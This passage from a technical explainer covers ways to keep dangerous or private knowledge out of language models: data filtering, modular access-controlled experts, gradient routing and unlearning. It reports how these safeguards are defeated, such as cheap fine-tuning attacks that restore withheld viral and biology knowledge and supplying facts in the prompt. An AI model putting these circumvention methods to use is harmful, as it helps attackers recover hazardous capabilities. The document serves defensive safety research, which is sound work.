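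The filters mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations rose by 0.23 for non-viral proteins, whether or not the training data included viruses. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.20 in the unfiltered models but only by 0.07 in those trained without viruses. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models therefore widened with size, as it did for Rathi and Radford with medical text. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between sizes are uncertain.

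Maiwald and colleagues removed the protection cheaply by fine-tuning the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld. Even the 3-billion-weight model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. They measured side effects in the 650-million-weight model, where fine-tuning made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse.

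### Why the two studies seem to disagree

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a strong defence against fine-tuning, whereas Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. But the attacks in the two studies were about the same size.

| | Language model | Protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Computation, in billions of billions of operations | about 13 | 14 to 24 |
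| Cost of one attack | about $50 | $47 to $79 |

The first figure for computation uses the common rule of six operations per weight per token, and the $50 is an estimate by Maiwald and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to compare the attack with. It takes ten thousand steps, far more than the few hundred that defeat other safeguards, but $50 is very little compared with the cost of training a model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), however, Casper went further than the paper's evidence supports, saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

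The protein and language model experiments still differ in some ways. Maiwald and colleagues tested the protein models on the same task that fine-tuning trained them for, predicting amino acids in viral proteins. The language models were trained on papers but tested with questions, which is a less direct use of the training material. The protein models also had a lower level of performance to reach, because even the unfiltered ESM-2 is weak on viruses compared with other protein models. Viral sequences are mostly public and ready to use, whereas someone attacking a language model needs a good collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting those documents may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which they used for their own attack, cost over $200,000 to make.

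### Teaching the subject again

Even if a compartment is perfectly empty or sealed, an attacker can get the same help in other ways. The most direct is to fine-tune the core on the missing subject, as in both relearning tests. Filtering can slow this down but cannot stop an attacker who has the weights and suitable data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that language models can now help people remove such safeguards from open biological models, which reduces the skill an attacker needs.

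It is unclear whether the attack becomes harder for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning, even relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. The two results are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount.

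Developers might make relearning slower by training against a subject as well as filtering it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered text with *gradient ascent* on medical text, which changes the weights to make predictions of that text worse. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. This method could suit dangerous know-how, but it is less suitable for private records, because training against the records would let them affect the weights.

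O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then trained models on the results. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

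A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of papers in the sensitive field and asked each with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

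How much this helps an attacker depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone whose search tool can find the passage could also have read it without the model. This is reassuring when the passage contains the answer, but less so when the hard part is understanding several technical papers and applying them to a particular problem, because a capable core might still help with that.

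The same weakness could be useful for access control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and keep the sensitive material in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. An ordinary access check would then protect the material, and an administrator could withdraw a document by deleting it. The protection would be limited for know-how that is already on the web, because a public user could paste it into the prompt. It could work well for a hospital's own records, which outsiders don't have.

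### Working it out from permitted material

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough clues for a model to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless facts. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single distance identifies the city, but the fine-tuned model could name it as Paris, and give its country and a typical food, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, or wrote down a mathematical function after seeing only examples of its results.

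The ability was unreliable, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), however, reports that models struggle to combine facts they learned separately in training, but do so easily when the same facts are in the prompt. The two findings are compatible. The Paris model had about 5,000 clues to a single hidden location, whereas a filter may leave only a few relevant facts, each about something different.

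These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had to do the task without writing out their reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can recall one fact, write it down, recall another and combine them, which turns the hard version of the task into the easy one. Rathi and Radford see an advantage for the defender in written reasoning, because a long passage about a forbidden subject gives an outside classifier much more to detect. They also warn that very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

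In a more practical example, the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, data that the filter would have allowed. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still performed worse. But its general skill carried over to viral proteins without any data about them.

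This kind of inference matters little for private records, but it limits the protection any compartment can guarantee for dangerous know-how. A developer who wanted to prevent it would have to remove more and more of the related science, which would make the model much less useful to biologists.

### One training run for every access profile

A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge. Roland and colleagues use the term *capability profile* for the set of abilities a particular group of users should get. With data filtering, each profile requires its own training run. If a company wants to grant or withhold knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and chemistry independently, there are sixteen possible profiles, and a fifth subject would double that number.

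Even one training run is expensive. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 H100 chips, and their pretraining contract for the whole project came to $476,000, though the models were far smaller than the leading ones. The company must then set aside server memory for each model, even if only a few laboratories have access to it.

A company can save some of the training cost by *branching*, which means training one filtered model, copying it, and training each copy further on one sensitive subject. Rathi and Radford think this could be done fairly efficiently, but the company still has to run every copy separately. LoRA adapters would let the copies share one base model, though Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may be too small to learn a whole subject as well as pretraining can.

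Other designs try to get several profiles from a single training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains sensitive knowledge into a removable region, and Roland and colleagues give each subject its own removable module. For five profiles, their method needs a fifth as much training as five filtered models.

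## One expert for each owner's data

A company with fifty code repositories might want a coding assistant that, for each engineer, uses only the repositories that engineer may read. Fifty repositories allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of permissions, about a quadrillion, which is too many to train a separate model on the permitted code for each. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a single model that serves all the combinations. The design aims for strict non-interference, meaning that code an engineer may not read has no effect on the output that engineer receives.

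### From program memory to training data

Computer scientists first defined non-interference in 1982, for ordinary programs. The definition divides a machine's memory into a low part, which everyone may see, and a high part, which is secret. A program satisfies non-interference if any two runs that start with the same low part also end with the same low part, whatever their high parts contain. A program that copies a secret salary into a public report fails. So does one that just prints "yes" in the report if the salary is above 100,000, because the public output still depends on the secret.

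Tiwari and colleagues apply the same idea to training data, which they divide into *security domains*, such as one repository each. A user's *access policy*, a, lists the domains that user may draw on. D and D′ are two training sets that agree on every domain in the list and can differ in any way elsewhere. The design satisfies non-interference for that policy if, for every query x,

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

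where M_D(a, x) is the probability distribution over all possible outputs from the model trained on D. The definition compares whole distributions because a secret could make some words slightly more likely without changing the most likely answer. It also covers the point at which the output stops.

The practical way to check this is to trace what each part of the system depends on, since nobody can train a model on every possible pair of datasets. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a sufficient condition: the distributions are equal if the system computes the output only from permitted data and from randomness unrelated to the excluded data. According to the paper, this describes a suitable architecture and is "not an automatic property of a language model".

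### Three repositories and two employees

Suppose a company has three repositories: Billing, Website and Kestrel, which holds the code for an unannounced product. Ana is allowed to read Billing and Website, and Ben is allowed to read all three. A second company is identical except that its Kestrel repository contains unrelated text. Under the definition, Ana must get exactly the same probabilities from both companies' models, whatever she types, while Ben's can differ because he has access to Kestrel.

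The simplest of the design's three parts is *parameter isolation*. The company starts with a model trained on public text, freezes it, and trains a separate expert on each repository. Replacing Kestrel's code with other text then changes only the Kestrel expert. Tiwari and colleagues compared five kinds of expert, from a complete copy of the model to an *adapter*, here a few small extra layers placed before each MLP. They chose adapters because, in tests with GPT-2, the adapter came within 0.1 per cent of the complete copy's performance.

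The company could now keep the Kestrel expert off for Ana, which would give it an execution guarantee. But it must also choose among the experts she may use. A normal mixture-of-experts model does this with a router trained on all the data, which is enough to break non-interference.

In this invented example, Ana starts a line of code that sets a discount rate. The Billing expert gives "0.15" a 50 per cent chance of coming next, and the Website expert gives it 10 per cent. The model averages the two probabilities using the router's weights. The Kestrel expert is off in both rows.

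| Contents of Kestrel during training | Weight on Billing | Weight on Website | Ana's chance of "0.15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhymes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 34% |
| Real product code | 0.3 | 0.7 | 22% |

Training on Kestrel's code changed how the router weights the other two experts, so Ana's output depends on a repository she cannot read. She has no nursery-rhyme company to compare with, but if her employer retrains the model every month, she could compare the model's answers from before and after Kestrel joined.

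### Choosing experts securely

*Secure gating*, the second part of the design, therefore has to rank experts using only information from the domains a user may access. Tiwari and colleagues offer three methods.

In the first, the user names the domain they are working in. The company has prepared a table of how well each expert predicts held-out text from each domain. The system looks up the named domain in the table, excludes the forbidden experts and picks the best few that remain. If Ana names Kestrel, the system stops with an error, because a ranking of experts by their performance on Kestrel's code would reveal something about that code.

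The second method works without a named domain. BERT, a public language model, turns the opening of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers, and the system compares this with similar lists for the permitted domains. It then adds a bonus for domains with more training data, because their experts are usually better:

score = similarity + λ × share of training data

where λ controls the size of the bonus. Even this simple formula could leak. If Billing has 3,000 files, Website 1,000 and Kestrel 4,000, then Ana's shares should be 75 and 25 per cent, counted over the two repositories she can read. Counting all 8,000 files would halve both shares, and her results would then depend on the size of Kestrel.

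For very large numbers of domains, the third method sorts similar domains into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster nearest to the user's text. Tiwari and colleagues compute each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone, but they form the clusters from all the domains, including forbidden ones. If Kestrel's code resembles both Billing and Website, it might pull those two into one cluster. If Kestrel's code were replaced with nursery rhymes, Billing and Website might fall into separate clusters, and Ana's request would reach only one of them. This variant therefore does not seem to satisfy the definition, although the paper presents it as secure. A company loses little by avoiding it, since the second method needs only 0.16 seconds to search 10,000 domains.

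The third part is *secure aggregation*, which combines the chosen experts, normally three. The main version runs them side by side and averages their predictions, giving each expert the weight

P(text so far | expert) ÷ the sum of this probability over the chosen experts.

If the Billing expert gave Ana's text so far twice the probability that the Website expert did, their weights are two-thirds and one-third, and "0.15" gets a 37 per cent chance. The calculation uses no forbidden data. Another version uses less compute by merging the chosen adapters into one and running the model once.

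### What the model gains and what it costs

Tiwari and colleagues simulated access restrictions with public text. They trained GPT-2 on 50 Reddit communities, and OPT, a language model from Meta, on 79 code repositories in five programming languages. They tested 500 random access policies for Reddit and 790 for code. The table shows how far perplexity fell compared with a model trained only on its original public data.

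| | Reddit (GPT-2) | Code (OPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, every domain open | 38% | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, no access control | 48% | about 75% |

The paper describes the figures of 38 per cent and 44 to 62 per cent as gains in accuracy, but they are reductions in perplexity for a user who is allowed to read everything. When the user could read only one Reddit community, the average reduction was smaller, at 11.5 per cent, mainly because a randomly chosen community is seldom relevant to the text. Models fine-tuned for a sample of the policies showed the same pattern.

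The secure model took at most 1.9 per cent longer to respond and used up to 13 per cent more memory per processor. But it ran three experts on three processors at once, so it needed about three times as much hardware for each request. Merging the adapters avoids the extra hardware, but with every Reddit community open, merging reduced perplexity by only 29 per cent.

The speed and accuracy results also come from different settings. In the speed test, the system read 100 tokens before choosing experts, but in the accuracy tests it read 10,000 by default. It could recognise many Reddit communities from 128 tokens, but needed about 8,000 for a few. A short prompt could easily make the system choose the wrong experts unless the user names the domain.

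### Differential privacy and retrieval

*Differential privacy* is a more established way to protect training data. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one record makes little difference to the result. A number called ε limits this difference, so that no outcome can become more than e^ε times as likely. In studies that Tiwari and colleagues cite, fine-tuning GPT-2 with ε = 8, a moderate setting, reduced its accuracy by between 1 and 40 per cent, even though this setting allows an outcome to become about 3,000 times as likely.

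The protection also weakens when related records need protecting together, because ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. The Reddit communities contain 3,000 to 900,000 samples each, so protecting even the smallest as a unit would raise an ε of 8 to 24,000, which is effectively no protection. Differential privacy also gives everyone the same model, so Ben, like Ana, would lose the benefit of Kestrel's code. With separate experts, Ben gets the full benefit and Ana's output does not depend on the code.

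Differential privacy is more practical when millions of people each need their own domain, since a separate adapter for every person would take a lot of compute and storage. It also protects private data if someone steals the weights. An expert trained without it may have memorised private text that the thief might extract. Non-interference doesn't prevent this because it covers only what users receive through the gate.

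Tiwari and colleagues also define an intermediate version, *ε-non-interference*, in which forbidden domains can change the probability of any set of outputs only by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the strict definition, while a small positive value might allow better answers to questions outside the user's own domains. They leave building such a system to future work.

A company could also keep private text in a searchable database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested for filtered models. Tiwari and colleagues see this as a complement to their design. Search works well when a few passages contain the answer, but a prompt can hold only so much text. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a large body of material or a style of writing.

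### FlexOlmo

In the example above, one company holds all the data and trains all the experts. Hospitals and publishers often cannot hand over their data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets each owner train an expert on its own machines and contribute only the weights. Most of the team work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models openly.

Each owner starts from the same public model and adds a second copy of its MLPs. The owner freezes the original MLPs and the attention layers, then trains the copy on private data. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts work reasonably well together. In an ablation with four sets of data, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without this coordinated training.

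The router's matrix has one row for each expert. An owner's row starts as the average of vectors computed from 1,000 of its documents and is then trained only on that owner's data. The operator stacks the rows to assemble the full model. Each owner's row is trained to compete with the public model but never with another owner's row. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from each private expert's score during training, so that the router sends the expert only text that clearly suits it. To leave an owner out, the operator deletes its expert and its row.

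The researchers tested this with a public model of 7 billion weights and seven other datasets, including news, academic papers and mathematics, which stood in for private data. The combined model has 37 billion weights and runs four of its eight experts for each token. It averaged 51.3 across the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

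This version satisfies the formal definition, provided the operator removes forbidden experts before the router ranks the rest. The shared parts are trained on public data, and each expert is trained on one owner's data.

An optional extra step raises the average to 52.4 but breaks the guarantee. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and Shi and colleagues then tune every row of the router on the combined selection. The documents are public, but the private data determined which ones the owner picked. If the operator later deletes the news expert, the remaining rows still reflect the choices that the news owner made. Strict non-interference therefore costs about one point here. (The abstract reports an average gain of 41 per cent over the public model, but a rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24 per cent.)

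Sharing weights could also let others extract training data, a risk the definition does not cover. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had them generate ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no mathematics data | 0.1% |
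| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the mathematics data | 1.6% |

They recommend that owners of private or sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy. This combines well with the gate, because the noise added during training limits what an expert's weights can reveal, while the gate limits who can use the expert.

### Successors in 2026

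FlexOlmo's experts are large, which becomes a problem as more owners join. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced most of them with low-rank adapters extracted from the finished experts without new training. Their best version had less than a third of the weights and scored 47.18 on average, against 45.46 for the full-size experts. They chose the ranks using some of the same tests, which may account for part of the gain. FlexMoRE keeps FlexOlmo's type of router, so it satisfies the definition only if nobody has tuned the router's rows together.

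The work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the hospitals, universities and public bodies that would benefit most from such models often hold useful data they cannot share. The project aims to let users download only the languages and subjects they need.

Other successors give up strict isolation to get better results. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing the shared layers worked badly in these stages. An expert for tool use scored 20.3, barely above the untrained base's 19.6, because it could not learn the new tokens that mark a function call. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised the score to 46.4.

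The researchers then averaged the shared layers across all the experts and trained the router on examples from every domain. This works well for their goal, which was to update one skill without retraining the rest. But it makes every user's output depend on every domain, even if the operator deletes an expert. An owner who requires strict isolation may find it easier to teach a model facts than new behaviors.

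*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) also starts from separately trained experts and claims formal privacy guarantees. Its threat model mainly requires that raw data never leave the owner. Public samples are selected by how closely they resemble each owner's private data, and the router and all the experts are then fine-tuned together on the selection. Different private data would have produced a different list of samples, so the list can carry private information even though the samples are public, contrary to what the paper argues. The method may still protect owners well enough for many purposes, but the resulting model does not satisfy non-interference.

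The pressure to tune routers jointly is likely to continue. *DistMoE* (2026) trains experts the way FlexOlmo does but reports that the resulting routers do not choose well enough among all the domains. One suggested reason is that the public row is never trained on public data alongside the private rows. Ai2's newer EMO project drops predefined domains and lets experts develop specialities during training. This may suit a general-purpose model, but an access policy needs each expert to have a defined source of data.

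### AdapterSwap

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) use LoRA adapters for much the same purpose. They group documents by who may read them and train one adapter for each group. In their example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The answer draws on patient records for the cardiologist and on payroll and supply costs for the finance officer.

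They tested the method on four models of about 7 billion weights, with 21 websites as the groups. They gave each model the first half of a document and measured how well it predicted the second half. Perplexity ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 with access to the right adapter and from 15.2 to 68.0 without it. A perplexity close to 1 means that the model is almost certain of each next word, so the low values suggest that the adapters had memorised much of the text.

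AdapterSwap isolates its adapters but not the component that chooses among them. Fleshman and colleagues fit that component to samples from every group, looking for the features that best distinguish the groups. Those features depend on the restricted groups too, so changing a restricted document could change which permitted adapter a user gets. AdapterSwap therefore prevents a forbidden adapter from running but does not achieve strict non-interference. Comparing the user's text separately with each permitted group, as in the second of the three gating methods above, would fix this.

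When an owner withdraws a document, the operator has to retrain only one adapter, which can take as little as 1/80 of the compute needed to fine-tune on the whole collection again. To remove every trace of the document, the operator would also have to refit the component that chooses among the adapters.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that role-specific adapters take a lot of resources to train and maintain as the number of roles grows. That is less of a problem when each adapter belongs to a group of documents instead of a type of employee, since users with different permissions can share adapters. The number of adapters could still grow quickly if many documents have unusual combinations of permitted readers, because each combination would need its own adapter.

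### What an isolated expert cannot prevent

Non-interference limits the influence of data placed in a restricted domain, not what the public base has already learned. The Reddit and code experiments show a related problem. When Tiwari and colleagues closed the community or repository a text came from but left many others open, the model lost only a little of its improvement because related experts compensated. That helps an engineer working on something new, but it is bad for a company that wants to withhold dangerous know-how.

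The protection also depends on somebody filing each document in the right domain. Suppose Ben copies Kestrel's price list into the Website repository. The Website expert learns the prices, and the assistant may then suggest them to Ana. Formally, non-interference still holds, since Ana has permission to read Website. Some such copying is almost certain in a company where many people work across projects, and under strict isolation the copied text would stay in the wrong expert until somebody noticed.

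## Training sensitive knowledge into a removable region

No classifier finds every sensitive passage in a large body of text, so some dangerous passages will be mislabelled. *Gradient routing* tolerates some of these errors. The developer trains one model on all the text in a single run, but limits which weights each passage can change. Passages labelled as sensitive change only a separate compartment of weights, which the developer can later set to zero.

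### Gradient routing

The method comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training works backwards from the error to find a gradient for every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients at chosen points by a *mask*, a set of numbers that depends on the text. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. The forward pass stays the same, so every component contributes to the prediction, even on text it will not learn from.

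In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 303 million weights and masked the gradients wherever the next word was "California". In layers 6 to 18, those cases could train only the weights that write to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, so related knowledge had gathered there even though the mask had never applied to those words.

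Another experiment tested whether routing could remove a subject from a small model trained on children's stories. The data to be forgotten were stories that mentioned trees or forests. When some of these stories lacked labels, routing and then deleting the extra neurons removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did. But the model also became worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

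A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, routed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The researchers measured the *loss*, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Deleting the neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text than on virology. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then trained it on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. So the method had removed some knowledge specific to virology, but the rest of the model had come to depend on the deleted neurons.

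### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues develop a variant called *Selective Gradient Masking*, or SGTM. Before training, the developer sets aside some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as the compartment. The rest of the network is the core. The developer then treats each passage according to its label.

| Label | Forward pass | Weights that change |
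|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Whole model runs | Compartment only |
| None, or uncertain | Whole model runs | All |
| Ordinary | Compartment set to zero | Core only |

Training on the passages labelled as ordinary teaches the core to work without the compartment, which should prevent the dependence that Cloud and colleagues encountered. In the main experiments, only 10 to 25 per cent of the ordinary text had this label. After training, the developer sets the compartment's weights to zero.

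A layer with one core neuron and one compartment neuron can illustrate a single training step. Each neuron multiplies its input by an in-weight and then by an out-weight, and the layer adds the two results. The input is 1. The core neuron's weights are 2 and 1, so it contributes 2. The compartment neuron's weights are 1 and 1, so it contributes 1. The output is therefore 3, but the correct output for this sensitive passage is 5.

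If the loss is half the square of the shortfall, the gradients for the core neuron's in-weight and out-weight are −2 and −4, and both gradients for the compartment neuron are −2. Training subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight. SGTM computes the same four gradients, then sets the core neuron's two to zero before updating any weights.

| After one step | Core in, out | Compartment in, out | Output | Output with compartment deleted |
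|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary training | 2.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.2 | 4.52 | 3.08 |
| Original gradient routing | 2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.2 | 4.24 | 2.8 |
| SGTM | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 3.44 | 2 |

The original version leaks because its mask blocks the gradient at the neuron's activation, the value between the in-weight and the out-weight. The in-weight's gradient has to pass through that point, so the in-weight stays at 2. But the out-weight's gradient depends only on the error and the activation, so the out-weight still learns from the sensitive passage. Cloud and colleagues also left some layers unmasked.

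Blocking at the activation also distorts training in the layers below. They should receive a gradient of −6, but with the core neuron blocked they receive only −2. SGTM sends the full −6 and discards the core's share separately at each layer. When Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on Wikipedia, the original finished training about where a model trained on filtered data had been after a fifth of its training.

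### Absorption

Suppose training on many labelled passages has brought the compartment neuron's contribution to 3, so the output is now 5. The next passage is similar but has no label. All the weights are allowed to change, but the error is zero, so none of them do, and the core still contributes 2. If the compartment had been off for that passage, the output would have been 2, and the core would have started learning the missing 3.

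Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. It occurs only if the compartment runs on unlabelled text. They found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that sends sensitive and ordinary text through separate experts. Unlabelled sensitive stories went to the ordinary expert, which had to learn them by itself.

In a real network the error never reaches zero, so it matters where the remaining updates go. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget data. They turned the masks off and measured the size of the gradients relative to the weights on unseen stories. The gradients from Spanish stories were mostly in the compartment, and those from English stories were mostly in the core.

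The evidence for absorption is weaker in the core's weights, which Spanish updated nearly as much as English did. If absorption were complete, Spanish should hardly have changed them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure the direction. Their model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the test shows how an established compartment behaves but not how one forms when the labels are poor. Roland and colleagues saw a similar tolerance for missing labels in their own design, and they still treat absorption as a candidate explanation.

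### Removing Spanish

The bilingual model had 64 million weights and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, which Claude had translated into Spanish. The compartment consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues left a random subset of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses some examples.

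Filtering became much less effective once even a few Spanish stories slipped through. SGTM got worse more slowly and removed more Spanish at every error rate above zero. It learned English less efficiently, though. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM finished about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80 per cent of its training. Its advantage in removing Spanish was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier has less reason to accept the loss of efficiency.

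Shilov and colleagues measured *leakage* into the core by how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to match the core's ability in Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. With the compartment deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. For a filter that missed the same stories, leakage would be 100 per cent by definition.

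Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when at most 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. It also fell steadily across four model sizes, from 8 million weights to 64 million, even though the compartment stayed the same size and so became a smaller share of the network. This is encouraging, but an eightfold range is a limited basis for predicting how a model thousands of times larger would behave.

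The leakage figures may also be somewhat too low. Deleting a compartment can leave a model giving unrealistically small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting one number for each word in the vocabulary, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage.

Random omissions are also easy label noise to handle, because every type of Spanish story still has labelled examples. A real classifier might miss a whole branch of a subject, such as older papers with unfamiliar terms, leaving no labelled examples to route that branch into the compartment. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) makes this distinction and uses monitors with systematic blind spots. It also reports the largest gradient-routing runs so far, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement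 learning (training by reward) and 32 billion in fine-tuning. But those runs route unwanted behaviour into adapters on a finished model, a different problem from keeping a subject out of the core while the model first learns it.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They took the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

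The table gives the *compute penalty*, which is how much less training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A penalty of 99 per cent means the model is as good at the subject as an ordinary model given 1 per cent of the training.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
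| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because they spent the time saved on reading more about them. (For SGTM's general penalty, the paper gives both 5 and 6 per cent.)

A general penalty of that size might be acceptable for a safety measure. The 38 per cent penalty in neighbouring subjects is more of a problem, because a restriction aimed at biology would also take a lot away from doctors and chemists. Some loss is unavoidable because the subjects overlap, but with the weak filter it was only 7 per cent, and nearly all the biology was still removed. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM gives a better trade-off, because it leaves less biology at any given level of skill in the neighbouring subjects. They share Rathi and Radford's worry that frontier models may learn from what a filter misses, but the Wikipedia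 experiment does not test this. A second run, with military history and warfare as the forget data, gave similar results.

The relearning test is the strongest evidence that the biology knowledge was really gone. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. One model had been treated with *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal activations on sensitive text while keeping them stable on other text.

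| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The ordinary model had about 137 million tokens of biology to learn from, and an attacker needed two-thirds as much text to restore the subject, which is close to teaching it again from the beginning. But at the prices that made attacks on filtered models cost $50, attacking a model this small would cost only about a dollar.

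SGTM's model had slightly lower general ability, which might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched that of SGTM's model. SGTM's model at first recovered faster than the weakly filtered one, but then their recovery followed the same path. Some of the biology was probably only hidden, but most of it was as hard to restore as if the model had never been trained on the articles.

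### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

RMU's poor result is typical. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone only if

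I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights must give no hint of which year was right. This resembles non-interference, but it applies to the weights as well as the answers, so it would also protect against someone who steals the model.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a relearning test. They make the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Because the facts are unrelated to one another, any answers the model recovers must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

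The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget data, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the fine-tuning attack restored at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure. But the attack recovered the answers even when RMU had been strong enough to ruin the model's performance on other subjects.

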